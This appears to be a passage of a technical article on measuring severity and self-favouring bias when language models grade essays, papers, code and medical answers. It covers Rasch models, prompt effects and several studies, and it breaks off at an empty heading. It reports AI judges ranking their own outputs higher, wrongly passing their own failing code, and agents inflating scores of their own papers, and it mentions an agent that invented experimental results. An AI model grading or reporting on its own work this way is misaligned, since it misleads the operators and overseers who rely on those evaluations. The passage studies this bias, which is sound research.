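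To remove this artefact, an analyst needs two independent human scores for each text, one to sort the texts by quality and one to compare with the model's score. Sunkavalli did this with four sets of English school essays, each marked by two trained raters. On two of the sets, all eleven models became stricter as the essays got better. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth, which had long narrative essays, the models generally became more lenient as quality rose. So the effect is real in some settings, but its direction isn't predictable.

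### The Rasch model, and when plain means are enough

So far, severity has been a number of points taken off every score. Researchers in educational measurement often use the many-facet Rasch model instead, which describes severity through odds. The equation for clinical examiners, with its terms for ability, difficulty and stringency, belongs to the same family. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied the following version to 17 models that rated news summaries:

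log( P(c + 1) / P(c) ) = θ(p) − ρ(r) − δ(d) − τ(c)

*P(c)* is the probability that the reviewer gives score *c*, and *P(c + 1)* is the probability of the next score up. The left side is the logarithm of the odds between the two. On the right side:

- θ(p) is the quality of text *p*, here a paper.
- ρ(r) is the severity of reviewer *r*. A higher value lowers the odds of the higher score.
- δ(d) is the severity of dimension *d*. Novelty, for example, may be harder to score well on than clarity. If each paper gets only one overall score, this term isn't needed.
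- τ(c) is the threshold between *c* and the next score up, and it is high when that particular step is hard to get.

If an average reviewer is equally likely to give a paper a 4 or a 6, the log odds of a 6 are 0. For a reviewer one unit more severe, the log odds are −1, or odds of 0.37, so it gives the 6 in only 27 of every 100 cases where it gives one of these two scores. For a stronger paper, with log odds of 3 for the average reviewer, the average reviewer gives the 6 in 95 of every 100 such cases and the stricter one in 88. The same increase in severity therefore lowers the chance of a 6 by 23 percentage points for the borderline paper and 7 for the stronger one.

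This is more realistic than the plain sum, which can predict scores below 0 or above 10 and treats every step on the scale as equally hard. The model can also be used when not every reviewer grades every paper, because the papers they have in common link the reviewers, as with the clinical examiners.

When every reviewer scores every paper (a complete crossed design), reviewers' mean scores are usually enough to compare their severity. In Sunkavalli's study, two separate methods of fitting the Rasch model ranked the AI models by severity in exactly the same order as simple mean differences did. The Rasch model is worth using when reviewers have scored different papers or when many scores sit at one end of the scale.

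The model gives each reviewer one severity for all papers, so it can't represent a reviewer that is strict only with good ones. It also assumes that all reviewers have the same thresholds, which is wrong if one of them uses only two of the scores. Reviewers may still disagree about which texts are good after the model adjusts for severity. Cong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.37 between the quality estimates from human raters and AI models. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only the expert raters and the larger models.

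### Twelve models grading the same essays

Sunkavalli's audit is the most thorough measurement of severity, though it covers school essays rather than papers. Its design and analyses were fixed before data collection. The main set contains 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's secondary-school examination. On average, Llama 3.3, the most lenient model, scored them 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, scored them 189 points below. The 219-point gap is 22% of the scale, and resampling the essays gives a range of 212 to 226 points.

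The models' correlations with the human marks do not reflect this gap. They all fall between 0.47 and 0.56, with Llama 3.3 at 0.50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.53.

The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them. This affects the zero point of the severity scale but not the gaps between models. If severity is measured against the average of the twelve models instead, their order and the 219-point gap stay the same. The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much stricter than Llama 3.3 is therefore stronger than the evidence that Llama 3.3 is lenient.

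The English essays have a better human benchmark. The two trained raters of each set differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient of the eleven models differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven reviewers will usually spread further than two, but the models' standard deviation was still about 8 to 15 times the one implied by the difference between the raters. Every model was also stricter than the human raters on every set.

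The order of strictness changed between the two languages. Llama 3.3 was the most lenient model on the Portuguese essays but stricter than most on the English ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved from strictest to the middle. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest on the English essays, with scores below the human raters' by 31% of the scoring range. Rewording the grading instructions changed the order little in Portuguese (a rank agreement of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order) but much more in English (0.56). Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero moved each model's mean score by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

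A model's strictness can change a lot from one version to the next. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points (13% of the scale) stricter from 4.5 to 4.6. Claude Opus became 19 points stricter from 4.5 to 4.6. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite, and Llama 4 was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3. The direction of change can differ within one model line, so one update doesn't predict the next.

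All the models ran on a hosted service, so some of each shift may come from the provider's software rather than the model. This makes little difference to an operator, because the scores change either way.

### What stricter instructions do

The obvious way to deal with a lenient reviewer is to ask it to be stricter. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions with ten different prompts. Four of them show the range of effects on a scale from 1 to 10:

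| Prompt | Mean excess over human score | Average distance from human score | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| Critical tone | +0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |
| Area chair guidance added | +0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| Past scores and a mark-down rule added | +0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |

ICLR's reviewer guidelines and rules of conduct barely changed the excess, which stayed at about 1.4. It fell sharply when the researchers added guidance on selectivity for area chairs, the senior academics who oversee the reviews of a group of papers. This guidance includes an instruction to choose the lower rating when in doubt.

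The last prompt in the table goes further by having the model form a rating and then usually lower it by about one point, or by up to two if the paper has noticeable weaknesses. This brings the mean almost exactly to the human level, as expected from a rule that subtracts roughly the known excess, but it makes the ranking of papers worse. Even with the best prompt, the model's rating of a typical paper was almost a full point from the human mean. Most of this gap is disagreement about individual papers, which no change in overall strictness can remove.

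With several reviewers, a further problem is that they don't respond equally to the same instruction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, compared a standard prompt with a strict one that demands concrete evidence for high ratings and forbids rewarding presentation for its own sake. Five models scored reworded versions of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions:

| Reviewer | Standard prompt | Strict prompt | Change |
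|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.70 | 6.52 | −1.18 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.98 | 4.75 | −2.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.37 | 4.43 | −1.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.45 | 4.76 | −0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.97 | 4.21 | −0.76 |

Under the strict prompt, the mean score across all five models fell by 1.36 points, and the rankings of the papers stayed mostly the same, with an average correlation of 0.86 between the two prompts. The gap between the most lenient and the strictest reviewer shrank only from 2.73 points to 2.31. But GPT-5 mini was 0.9 points more lenient than GPT-5.5 under the standard prompt and 0.3 points stricter under the strict one. A severity measured with one prompt is therefore not valid for another, even for the same models.

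### Current models

A model's developer does not reliably predict how strict it is. OpenAI's models were strict and Google's lenient at Agents4Science (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and on the 300 ICLR papers (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). However, Claude Sonnet 5 was stricter than both OpenAI models in the table above, and newer Google models do not fit the pattern at all.

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six reviewers score 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. Each submission carried the same statement that its authors had used no AI. Five of the reviewers are language models, which gave ratings without writing a review first. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model that returns a probability for each possible rating, and the table uses the most likely one.

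| Reviewer | Mean score, 0 to 10 | Share rated 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

None of the six models has an acceptance rate close to ICLR's 2026 rate of 27.4%. They also disagree on how to rank the papers, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.15 to 0.66. The study did not include an OpenAI model.

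The gap between Jev and Claude Haiku is the largest of the published ones compared here, as a share of the scale:

| Texts | Reviewers | Gap between strictest and most lenient | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchArena papers | 3 | 2.80 out of 10 | 28% |
| Agents4Science papers | 3 | 1.93 out of 5 | 39% |
| Portuguese essays | 12 | 219 out of 1,000 | 22% |
| English essays, four sets | 11 | Varies by set | 15–33% |
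| ICLR 2027 submissions | 6 | 4.48 out of 10 | 45% |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because a group with more reviewers is more likely to include an extreme one. They also understate how much severity matters, since models use only part of the scale. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a review system called AgentReview gave mostly scores between 4 and 6, which didn't clearly separate papers that met the acceptance standard from those that didn't. A one-point difference in severity is half the width of that range.

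*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on current models. In November 2026, Guo had twenty of these models review the same 24 ICLR 2027 submissions. The new ICLR form has four ratings, and a 3 or 4 counts as a recommendation to accept.

| Reviewer | Share of papers rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
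| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
| OpenAI models | 0–29% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Anthropic released all five Opus versions between February and September 2026, and over that time they went from far more generous than the human reviewers to much stricter. Google's models also became stricter, and two of its Gemini 4 models are now stricter than the most lenient of OpenAI's. Larger random samples confirmed the change, with a fall of 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 (183 submissions) and 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen (60 submissions).

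Guo also tried to close the gap by telling the models in the prompt that about 30% of submissions get in and that roughly the top 30% should receive a 3 or 4. Opus 5.5's acceptance rate stayed at 12%, while Opus 4.6's rose to 92%. This is less surprising given that a model reading one paper at a time cannot see how many others it has accepted.

To find the source of the change, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews and had both Opus versions rate the remaining criticism. The share of accept ratings was 35 percentage points lower for Opus 5.5's criticism than for Opus 4.6's, averaged over the two scorers. An OpenAI model that rated the same texts produced the same difference. Much of the new severity is therefore in Opus 5.5's written criticism rather than its choice of score. Its reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, and a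 check against the papers found that most of the weaknesses listed by each model were supported.

Newer models also criticise different parts of a paper. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) found that about half or more of the criticisms from recent GPT and Claude models were based at least partly on appendices, compared with under 30% for GPT-5. But this can't explain the fall in the Opus ratings, because Guo cut every paper off at the references.

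A reviewer that finds more real problems should give lower scores, so higher severity is not always a fault. Whether the extra criticisms are serious enough to reject a paper is a separate question.

### Measuring severity for a particular grading

Published severity figures are a poor substitute for measuring severity yourself. Gemini 4 Argon placed 80% of papers on the accept side in Leysen and colleagues' study but 33% in Guo's. Both studies used ICLR 2027 submissions, but their rating scales, instructions and reasoning settings differed. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human reviewers on rejected papers and posters in the 300-paper study but was far more generous than human reviewers on Guo's form. A useful measurement needs to use the same model version, prompt, form and settings as the real grading.

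The calculation itself is short. Both reviewers score the same *n* papers, and the severity of A relative to B is the mean of the differences:

D = mean of [ S(B, p) − S(A, p) ]

Its standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. A few dozen papers are enough to measure a large gap. In Guo's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5, the accept shares differed by 68 percentage points on 22 papers, with a margin of about 18 points either way, and by 44 points on 57 other papers, with a margin of 12.

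An operator who uses a pass mark should check the share of papers that pass as well as the mean score. On Guo's four-point scale, the mean scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 differ by only about 0.7, but nearly all of that difference falls on the step from 2 to 3, which decides acceptance. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews, while human reviewers used the extreme ratings much more often.

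When a reviewer gives nearly every paper the same rating, the ratings show how severe it is but barely distinguish the papers from one another. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 submissions. Guo also asked the models to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions, which recovered some of the missing distinctions. On 40 ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, the chance that GPT-6 Astra ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one was 51% using its ratings, no better than guessing, and 72% using its percentiles. Percentiles also change less between model versions. The percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73 on the 57 papers, even though the two models' accept shares on those papers differed by 44 points.

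The choice of papers can also distort the result. A model may remember a published paper and whether it was accepted, which makes the model look more lenient towards accepted papers than it would be towards new ones. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers it claimed to recognise, when Guo would have expected about 5. Papers that appeared after the model's training avoid this problem, although their final decisions may not be available yet.

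Repeated runs show how much of a difference between models is noise, but a reviewer's consistency needs to be read together with its severity, because a reviewer that fails everything is always consistent. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges of research by AI agents. Over four runs, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade each time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. On the stricter decision that combines two criteria, GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent, partly because it never passed any submissions.

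## Testing whether a model favours its own papers

The nine means from ResearchArena could not show whether Codex favoured its own papers or was harder on papers with false numbers. Other researchers have used stricter tests. Some give the same text to a model from the same family as the one that wrote it and to models from other families, some change only the label on the text, and some count only mistakes that a program can confirm.

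Judges that checked reviews against a list of known errors showed no self-favouring, but each of eight models ranked its own medical answers higher than the other seven did. The most likely reason for the difference is that ranking answers depends more on the judge's opinion than checking for known errors does. Scoring a whole paper also depends heavily on opinion.

### One same-family judge and two outsiders

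Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then had twelve AI systems review them. Three judges, one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read every review and decided which planted errors it had found. Eight of the systems ran on models from only one of these developers, so each had one same-family judge and two outside judges. For each such system *s*, the researchers calculated

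Δ(s) = detection rate according to the same-family judge − mean rate according to the two outside judges

This raw difference also reflects how lenient each judge is, so the researchers calculated an adjusted difference too, which measures each judge's rate relative to that judge's average across all systems.

The OpenAI judge was usually more generous than the other two. Over all the astrophysics reviews, its detection rate was 38.3%, compared with 36.5% for Anthropic's judge and 35.2% for Google's, which puts it about 2.4 percentage points above their average. For the astrophysics reviews GPT-5.5 wrote with a one-sentence prompt, its rate was only 1.41 points above theirs. That gap alone would look like mild self-favouring, but by its own standards the OpenAI judge was 1 point harder on GPT-5.5.

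Averaged over the eight systems, the differences in percentage points were:

| Papers | Raw difference | Adjusted difference | 95% interval, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | −1.37 | −1.31 | −2.36 to −0.34 |
| Machine learning | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.73 to +0.65 |

Self-favouring would make these numbers positive. The adjustment slightly understates any real self-favouring, because a judge's average includes its verdicts on its own family. The raw differences don't have this problem, and they aren't positive either. Of the 16 adjusted differences for single systems, only one was clearly above zero (+2.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a detailed prompt), and three were clearly below.

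Zubeldia and colleagues also looked at the cases where one judge disagreed with the other two. If all judges dissented equally often, the same-family judge would be the dissenter in a third of these cases. It was the dissenter in 25.2% of the astrophysics cases and 23.2% of the machine-learning ones. The most informative cases are those where only one judge credited the review with finding an error. Self-favouring would push the same-family judge's share of these above a third, but its share was 16.9% in astrophysics and 24.3% in machine learning.

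Neither test can detect a habit that all three judges share, and they may all accept detections too readily. When one of the researchers checked 132 verdicts on one paper without seeing the panel's decisions, the researcher and the panel disagreed on five. In all five, the panel had accepted a detection that the researcher rejected.

The task also left little room for opinion, because the judges had a list of the planted errors. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. A similar panel judged whether criticisms of unaltered papers were valid, without such a list, and its verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. The test for self-favouring covered only the task with the list.

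### Eight models ranking medical answers

For Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models from four developers each answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. The main measure is

rank bias = mean rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

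Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means that a model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. A judge's leniency does not affect its ranks. The judges also scored the answers from 0 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. The score bias is the score a model gives its own answer minus the mean score the other judges give it, with no adjustment for severity.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The mean ranks below are calculated from the published biases and the share of rivals that each model ranked below itself.

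| Model | Mean rank it gave itself | Mean rank from the others | Rank bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
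| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. Terra probably grades all answers severely, but its own less so. Raw scores alone would make it seem to underrate its own answers.

Rank bias is also flawed, because it can't exceed a model's distance from first place. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5 at about 2.0, so its bias could hardly have been larger than the measured 0.97. The model's position in the middle of the table therefore doesn't show that it favours itself less than Terra does.

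The bias appeared even with the models' names hidden, and showing the names on 200 of the questions changed it only from 1.24 places to 1.15. Dropping the five criteria also made little difference (1.26 places on 100 questions). In 200 simulated patient consultations, the bias was smaller but still present, at between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation.

Ansari and colleagues also compared judges by family. The two judges from the author's developer ranked an answer 1.27 places higher on average than the six from other developers. One of the two is the author itself, so this average doesn't directly show what a same-family judge does. Together with the rank bias, though, it gives a rough answer. Let *s* be the author's advantage over the six outsiders' ranking and *f* the advantage that the other model in the family gives:

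(s + f) / 2 = 1.27

s − f / 7 = 1.22

The second equation contains *f* because the family's other model is one of the seven judges in that comparison. Solving the equations gives *s* as about 1.4 and *f* as about 1.2. So on average a same-family model favoured an answer almost as much as its author did, although this may not hold for each of the four families.

All these figures use other models' judgments as the reference point. Physicians have not finished their blinded review of the answers, so when GPT-5.6 Sol and the other judges differ by three places, nobody yet knows which ranking is more accurate.

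### Mistakes that a program can check

A test with known right answers avoids that problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge one another's computer programs, deciding for each of 5,685 tests whether the code would pass it. Running the tests gave the correct verdicts. The measure of self-favouring is a ratio:

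ratio = share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes / the same share for unrelated models' failures

A value of 1 means no self-favouring. Only failures count, so a model gets no credit for writing better code. A generally lenient judge has a high share in both the numerator and the denominator, so general leniency alone does not move the value away from 1.

The ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5's ratio is less extreme than it looks, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and rarely made errors on other models' code. The bugs left in a strong programmer's code may also be harder for any judge to spot. When the researchers grouped the programs by how often the twelve judges got them wrong, GPT-5 still had ratios of about 14 in the two hardest groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratios in those groups fell to 1.13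 and 1.98, neither distinguishable from 1, so difficulty may explain part of its result.

A model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it again when judging that code. This would produce a high ratio even if the model had no preference for its own work. The effect is just as harmful in paper grading, because the model would fail to notice its own flaws when reviewing.

On simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin. Pombal and colleagues also tested medical conversations with more subjective criteria, and treated the majority vote of five models as correct. After subtracting each judge's average leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small model Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. But five of the twelve models underrated themselves, and the average was only +1.4. As with Codex,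 Claude Code and Kimi Code, a few models account for most of the effect.

### Removing style and changing labels

Chae and colleagues had each of their ten models choose its story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, 20 at a time, and repeat this 30 times. The models wrote no new text, so the selections didn't carry their writing style, but they still reflected each model's preferences. A simple classifier identified the right model from its selections 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

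The ten models then scored all 300 selections three times each, without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. A regression that controlled for each judge's severity and each selector's quality still showed a small preference of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, but it came from two models that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. Without those two, the estimate was 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.06.

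This figure is also an average. When the researchers let the preference vary by judge, its standard deviation across models was 0.4 to 0.6 points, depending on the criterion. Some models may therefore favour their own selections while others score their own lower.

In the second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge itself and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points over the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label.

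Compared with their scores without labels, six models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores in both cases, but more for selections labelled as another's.

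The real author made almost no difference in this second experiment (0.02 points). This isn't separate evidence against self-favouring, because the experiment matched selections using the judge's own unlabelled scores, which would already reflect any preference it had.

The same researchers repeated the label test with 90 research proposals, which are much closer to papers. An "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. These effects were smaller than those on the story ingredients.

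### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

A model could also prefer AI-written papers in general. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 ICLR papers by human authors and had an agent running on DeepSeek models write 100 more on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 reviewed them all. The average scores were close, at 6.21 for the AI papers and 5.94 for the human papers, but 78% of the AI papers reached the pass mark of 6, compared with 49% of the human papers. In direct comparisons on the same topic, the AI paper won 66% of the time and the human paper 26%.

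The researchers took the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer had rated the AI paper furthest ahead and asked two human annotators to choose the better paper in each, without telling them which was which. Of the 30 judgements, however, 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the AI paper and 3 were ties. This is weak evidence of a general bias. If the annotators had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. These pairs were also the ones where the AI reviewer was most likely to have overrated the AI paper by chance.

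The AI papers pose a further difficulty because the agent never ran any experiments; it predicted the results and wrote them up. Invented results can be made tidy, and a reviewer that has only the manuscript may score the papers highly for that reason, without preferring AI writing.

The other reviewers' scores suggest that DeepSeek wasn't favouring its own work in particular. On three topics, the AI papers led by 0.26 points when DeepSeek-R1 scored them, 0.18 when GPT-4o did and 0.35 when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did. DeepSeek's figure is close to the average of the other two, so whatever raised the AI papers' scores affected all three reviewers.

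Chae and colleagues removed style from their experiment, whereas Li, Gu and colleagues added AI style by having a language model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This is the best evidence in the study that AI-style writing itself raises scores, because the rephrasing did not change the content.

Using real ICLR reviews, Sharma and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Assisted reviews had seemed to favour assisted papers by an extra 0.38 points. To test this, they compared the assisted and unassisted review scores for each of 10,945 papers that had both. Assisted reviews were 0.34 points higher for assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for the rest, a difference of only 0.10 (p = 0.058). Among accepted papers, there was no significant difference in a regression.

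One result in the same study did point to favouritism. For papers of middling quality, the regression estimated the extra leniency at about 0.5 points. The comparison within papers found no significant effect at any quality level, but it had only about 65 assisted papers in each of the middle groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews. Its ratings exceeded the human ones by 2.25 points for assisted papers and 1.62 for the others. This 0.63-point gap can be explained without favouritism, because GPT-4o rated nearly every paper between 6 and 7, while unassisted reviewers rated the assisted papers 0.97 points lower than the others. A reviewer that gave every paper the same score would also exceed the human ratings by more on the weaker papers.

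Leniency towards weak papers doesn't fully explain the *LLM-REVAL* result. It can bring their scores close to those of better papers, but not above them. If the AI papers were worse, something else must have raised their scores, and the rephrasing test makes style a good candidate. If they were no worse as written, perhaps because of their invented results, there may be little bias to explain. Human scores for all 200 papers, from people who read them under the same conditions, would show which is true.

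### Four possible causes

A reviewer might favour its own papers because it recognises its own text, because the style is familiar, because it has the same standards as a reviewer that it had as an author, or because something tells it that the paper is its own. These causes predict different things:

| Cause | If names are hidden | If another model rewrites the text | Other papers that benefit |
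|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising its own text | Preference remains | Disappears | Those it mistakes for its own |
| Familiar style | Remains | Disappears | Any in the same style |
| Shared standards | Remains | Remains | Any with the same approach |
| Labels | Disappears | Remains if the label stays | Any labelled as its own |

Models that are better at identifying their own text also tend to favour it more. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found this correlation, and Pombal and colleagues found it again. But a model with a very distinctive style would easily recognise its own writing and would probably also find it familiar, so the correlation doesn't show which of these causes the favouring. A better test is to ask the reviewer who wrote each paper and check whether it also gives higher scores to papers it wrongly identifies as its own. Recognition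 is unlikely to be the only cause, because judges in the medical results favoured answers written by other models in their family.

Researchers often measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Pombal and colleagues found that self-favouring was less strongly linked to perplexity than to recognition or length. The rephrasing test in *LLM-REVAL* shows that style affects scores, but not whether models favour their own style. An operator could test this by having two models rephrase the same human-written papers and checking whether each gives higher scores to its own versions.

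Shared standards fit the code results best, since whether code passes a test doesn't depend on its style. They also fit the preference within families. The story experiment is evidence against them, because the selections reflected each model's taste but the models didn't prefer their own on average.

All AI reviewers share many standards. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Reviews by two different AI models overlapped by 21.0%, and reviews by two humans by 3.1%. Shared standards can lead models to favour AI papers over human ones, but they can't make one model prefer its own papers to another model's.

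Labels clearly affected the scores in the story experiment, but naming the model that wrote each medical answer slightly reduced self-favouring. The wording may explain the difference. "Your own selection" is unambiguous, but a model may not recognise "GPT-5.6 Terra" as its own name. If so, removing model names from a prompt that still says "review your paper" would leave the more important clue in place.

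A single experiment on whole papers could separate most of these causes. Reviewers would grade each paper in its original form and in a version rewritten, with the numbers unchanged, by a model that is neither an author nor a reviewer. They would see each version under three conditions: unlabelled, labelled "your own paper", and labelled "another model's paper". Self-favouring that appears only in the unlabelled originals comes from how the paper is written, because reviewers either recognise their own text or prefer its style. Self-favouring that remains in the unlabelled rewrites comes from shared standards. The difference in grades between the two labels shows the effect of telling reviewers whose paper it is.

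### Which results apply to whole papers

Reviewing a paper combines several of these tasks. Comparing a table with a results file is much like checking a review against a list of known errors, so the reassuring result from Zubeldia and colleagues applies best to that task. Deciding whether code implements the paper's method is closer to the programming test, where some models often missed their own failures. Rating novelty, significance and overall quality depends most on opinion, as ranking the medical answers did.

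The bias seen in the medical judges probably won't be the same size in paper review, because those judges saw their own answer next to seven others, while paper reviewers usually score one paper at a time. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-favouring when judges compared two outputs directly than when they scored each one separately. An operator who ranks papers by direct comparison should therefore expect more self-favouring than one who collects separate scores.

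The differences between models seem to carry over from one study to another. OpenAI's models showed the most self-favouring in the medical rankings and the programming test, and Codex, which also ran on an OpenAI model, had the largest surplus in ResearchArena, at 1.35 points. This makes it more plausible that part of Codex's surplus is real self-favouring, though the accuracy of its papers remains a good alternative explanation. The pattern isn't universal, since the OpenAI judge in the error-checking study was slightly harder on GPT-5.5's reviews than the judge's usual severity would predict.

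Label effects matter most before the final review. An agent that scores its own draft in the session where it wrote it can see the whole history of the work. The only way to hide the author's identity at that point is to give the draft to a fresh session or to another model.

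## What goes wrong when one model grades its own work

If every model grades only its own papers, the most lenient grader can look like the best author. This can happen even when no model favours itself, and adding papers or repeating reviews doesn't correct it. Similarly, when an agent revises its work until it gives itself a high enough score, the rising score doesn't show that the work has improved.

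### Ranking three agents by their own scores

Leaving out noise, the mean score that agent A gives its own papers is m + q(A) + l(A) + g(A): the overall level, the papers' quality, A's leniency and A's self-favouring. Subtracting the same sum for agent B removes the overall level:

S(A, A) − S(B, B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + [l(A) − l(B)] + [g(A) − g(B)]

Anyone comparing the two authors wants only the first bracket. The self-scores give the total of all three.

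In ResearchArena, this total puts the agents in the wrong order:

| Agent | Mean self-score | Rank | Mean from all three reviewers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 5.0 | 1 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Codex | 3.9 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 |

Differences in reviewer severity affect the left-hand ranking, where each agent has a different reviewer, but they cancel out in the right-hand ranking because the same three reviewers scored every agent's papers.

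The scores that the agents gave one another's papers are enough to estimate quality and leniency, as in the earlier split of the nine means. Whatever remains of the self-scores is self-favouring:

| Comparison | Gap in self-scores | Quality | Leniency | Self-favouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code minus Claude Code | +0.4 | −1.1 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Kimi Code minus Codex | +1.1 | −0.7 | +3.2 | −1.4 |
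| Claude Code minus Codex | +0.7 | +0.4 | +1.4 | −1.1 |

Kimi Code's papers were 0.7 points worse than Codex's by this estimate, but Kimi Code was also 3.2 points more lenient. (The gap between their overall means as reviewers was only 2.8, because those means include the self-scores.)

Self-favouring made the ranking less wrong, because Codex's surplus on its own papers, whatever its cause, offset part of its severity. Without self-favouring, the three self-scores would be about 5.05 for Kimi Code, 4.35 for Claude Code and 2.55 for Codex, and Kimi Code's lead over Codex would grow from 1.1 points to 2.5. Hiding who wrote each paper may reduce self-favouring, but it wouldn't fix this comparison.

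A significance test wouldn't help either. The difference between two self-scores has a standard error of about 0.3, and Kimi Code's lead over Codex is nearly four standard errors, which would normally be strong evidence. Adding more papers would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

An outside reviewer also scored Kimi Code's papers lowest on average. Zhang and colleagues ran all 117 papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that reads only the manuscript. It gave Claude Code's papers 5.45 on average, Codex's 4.93 and Kimi Code's 4.24.

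### What "drift" means here

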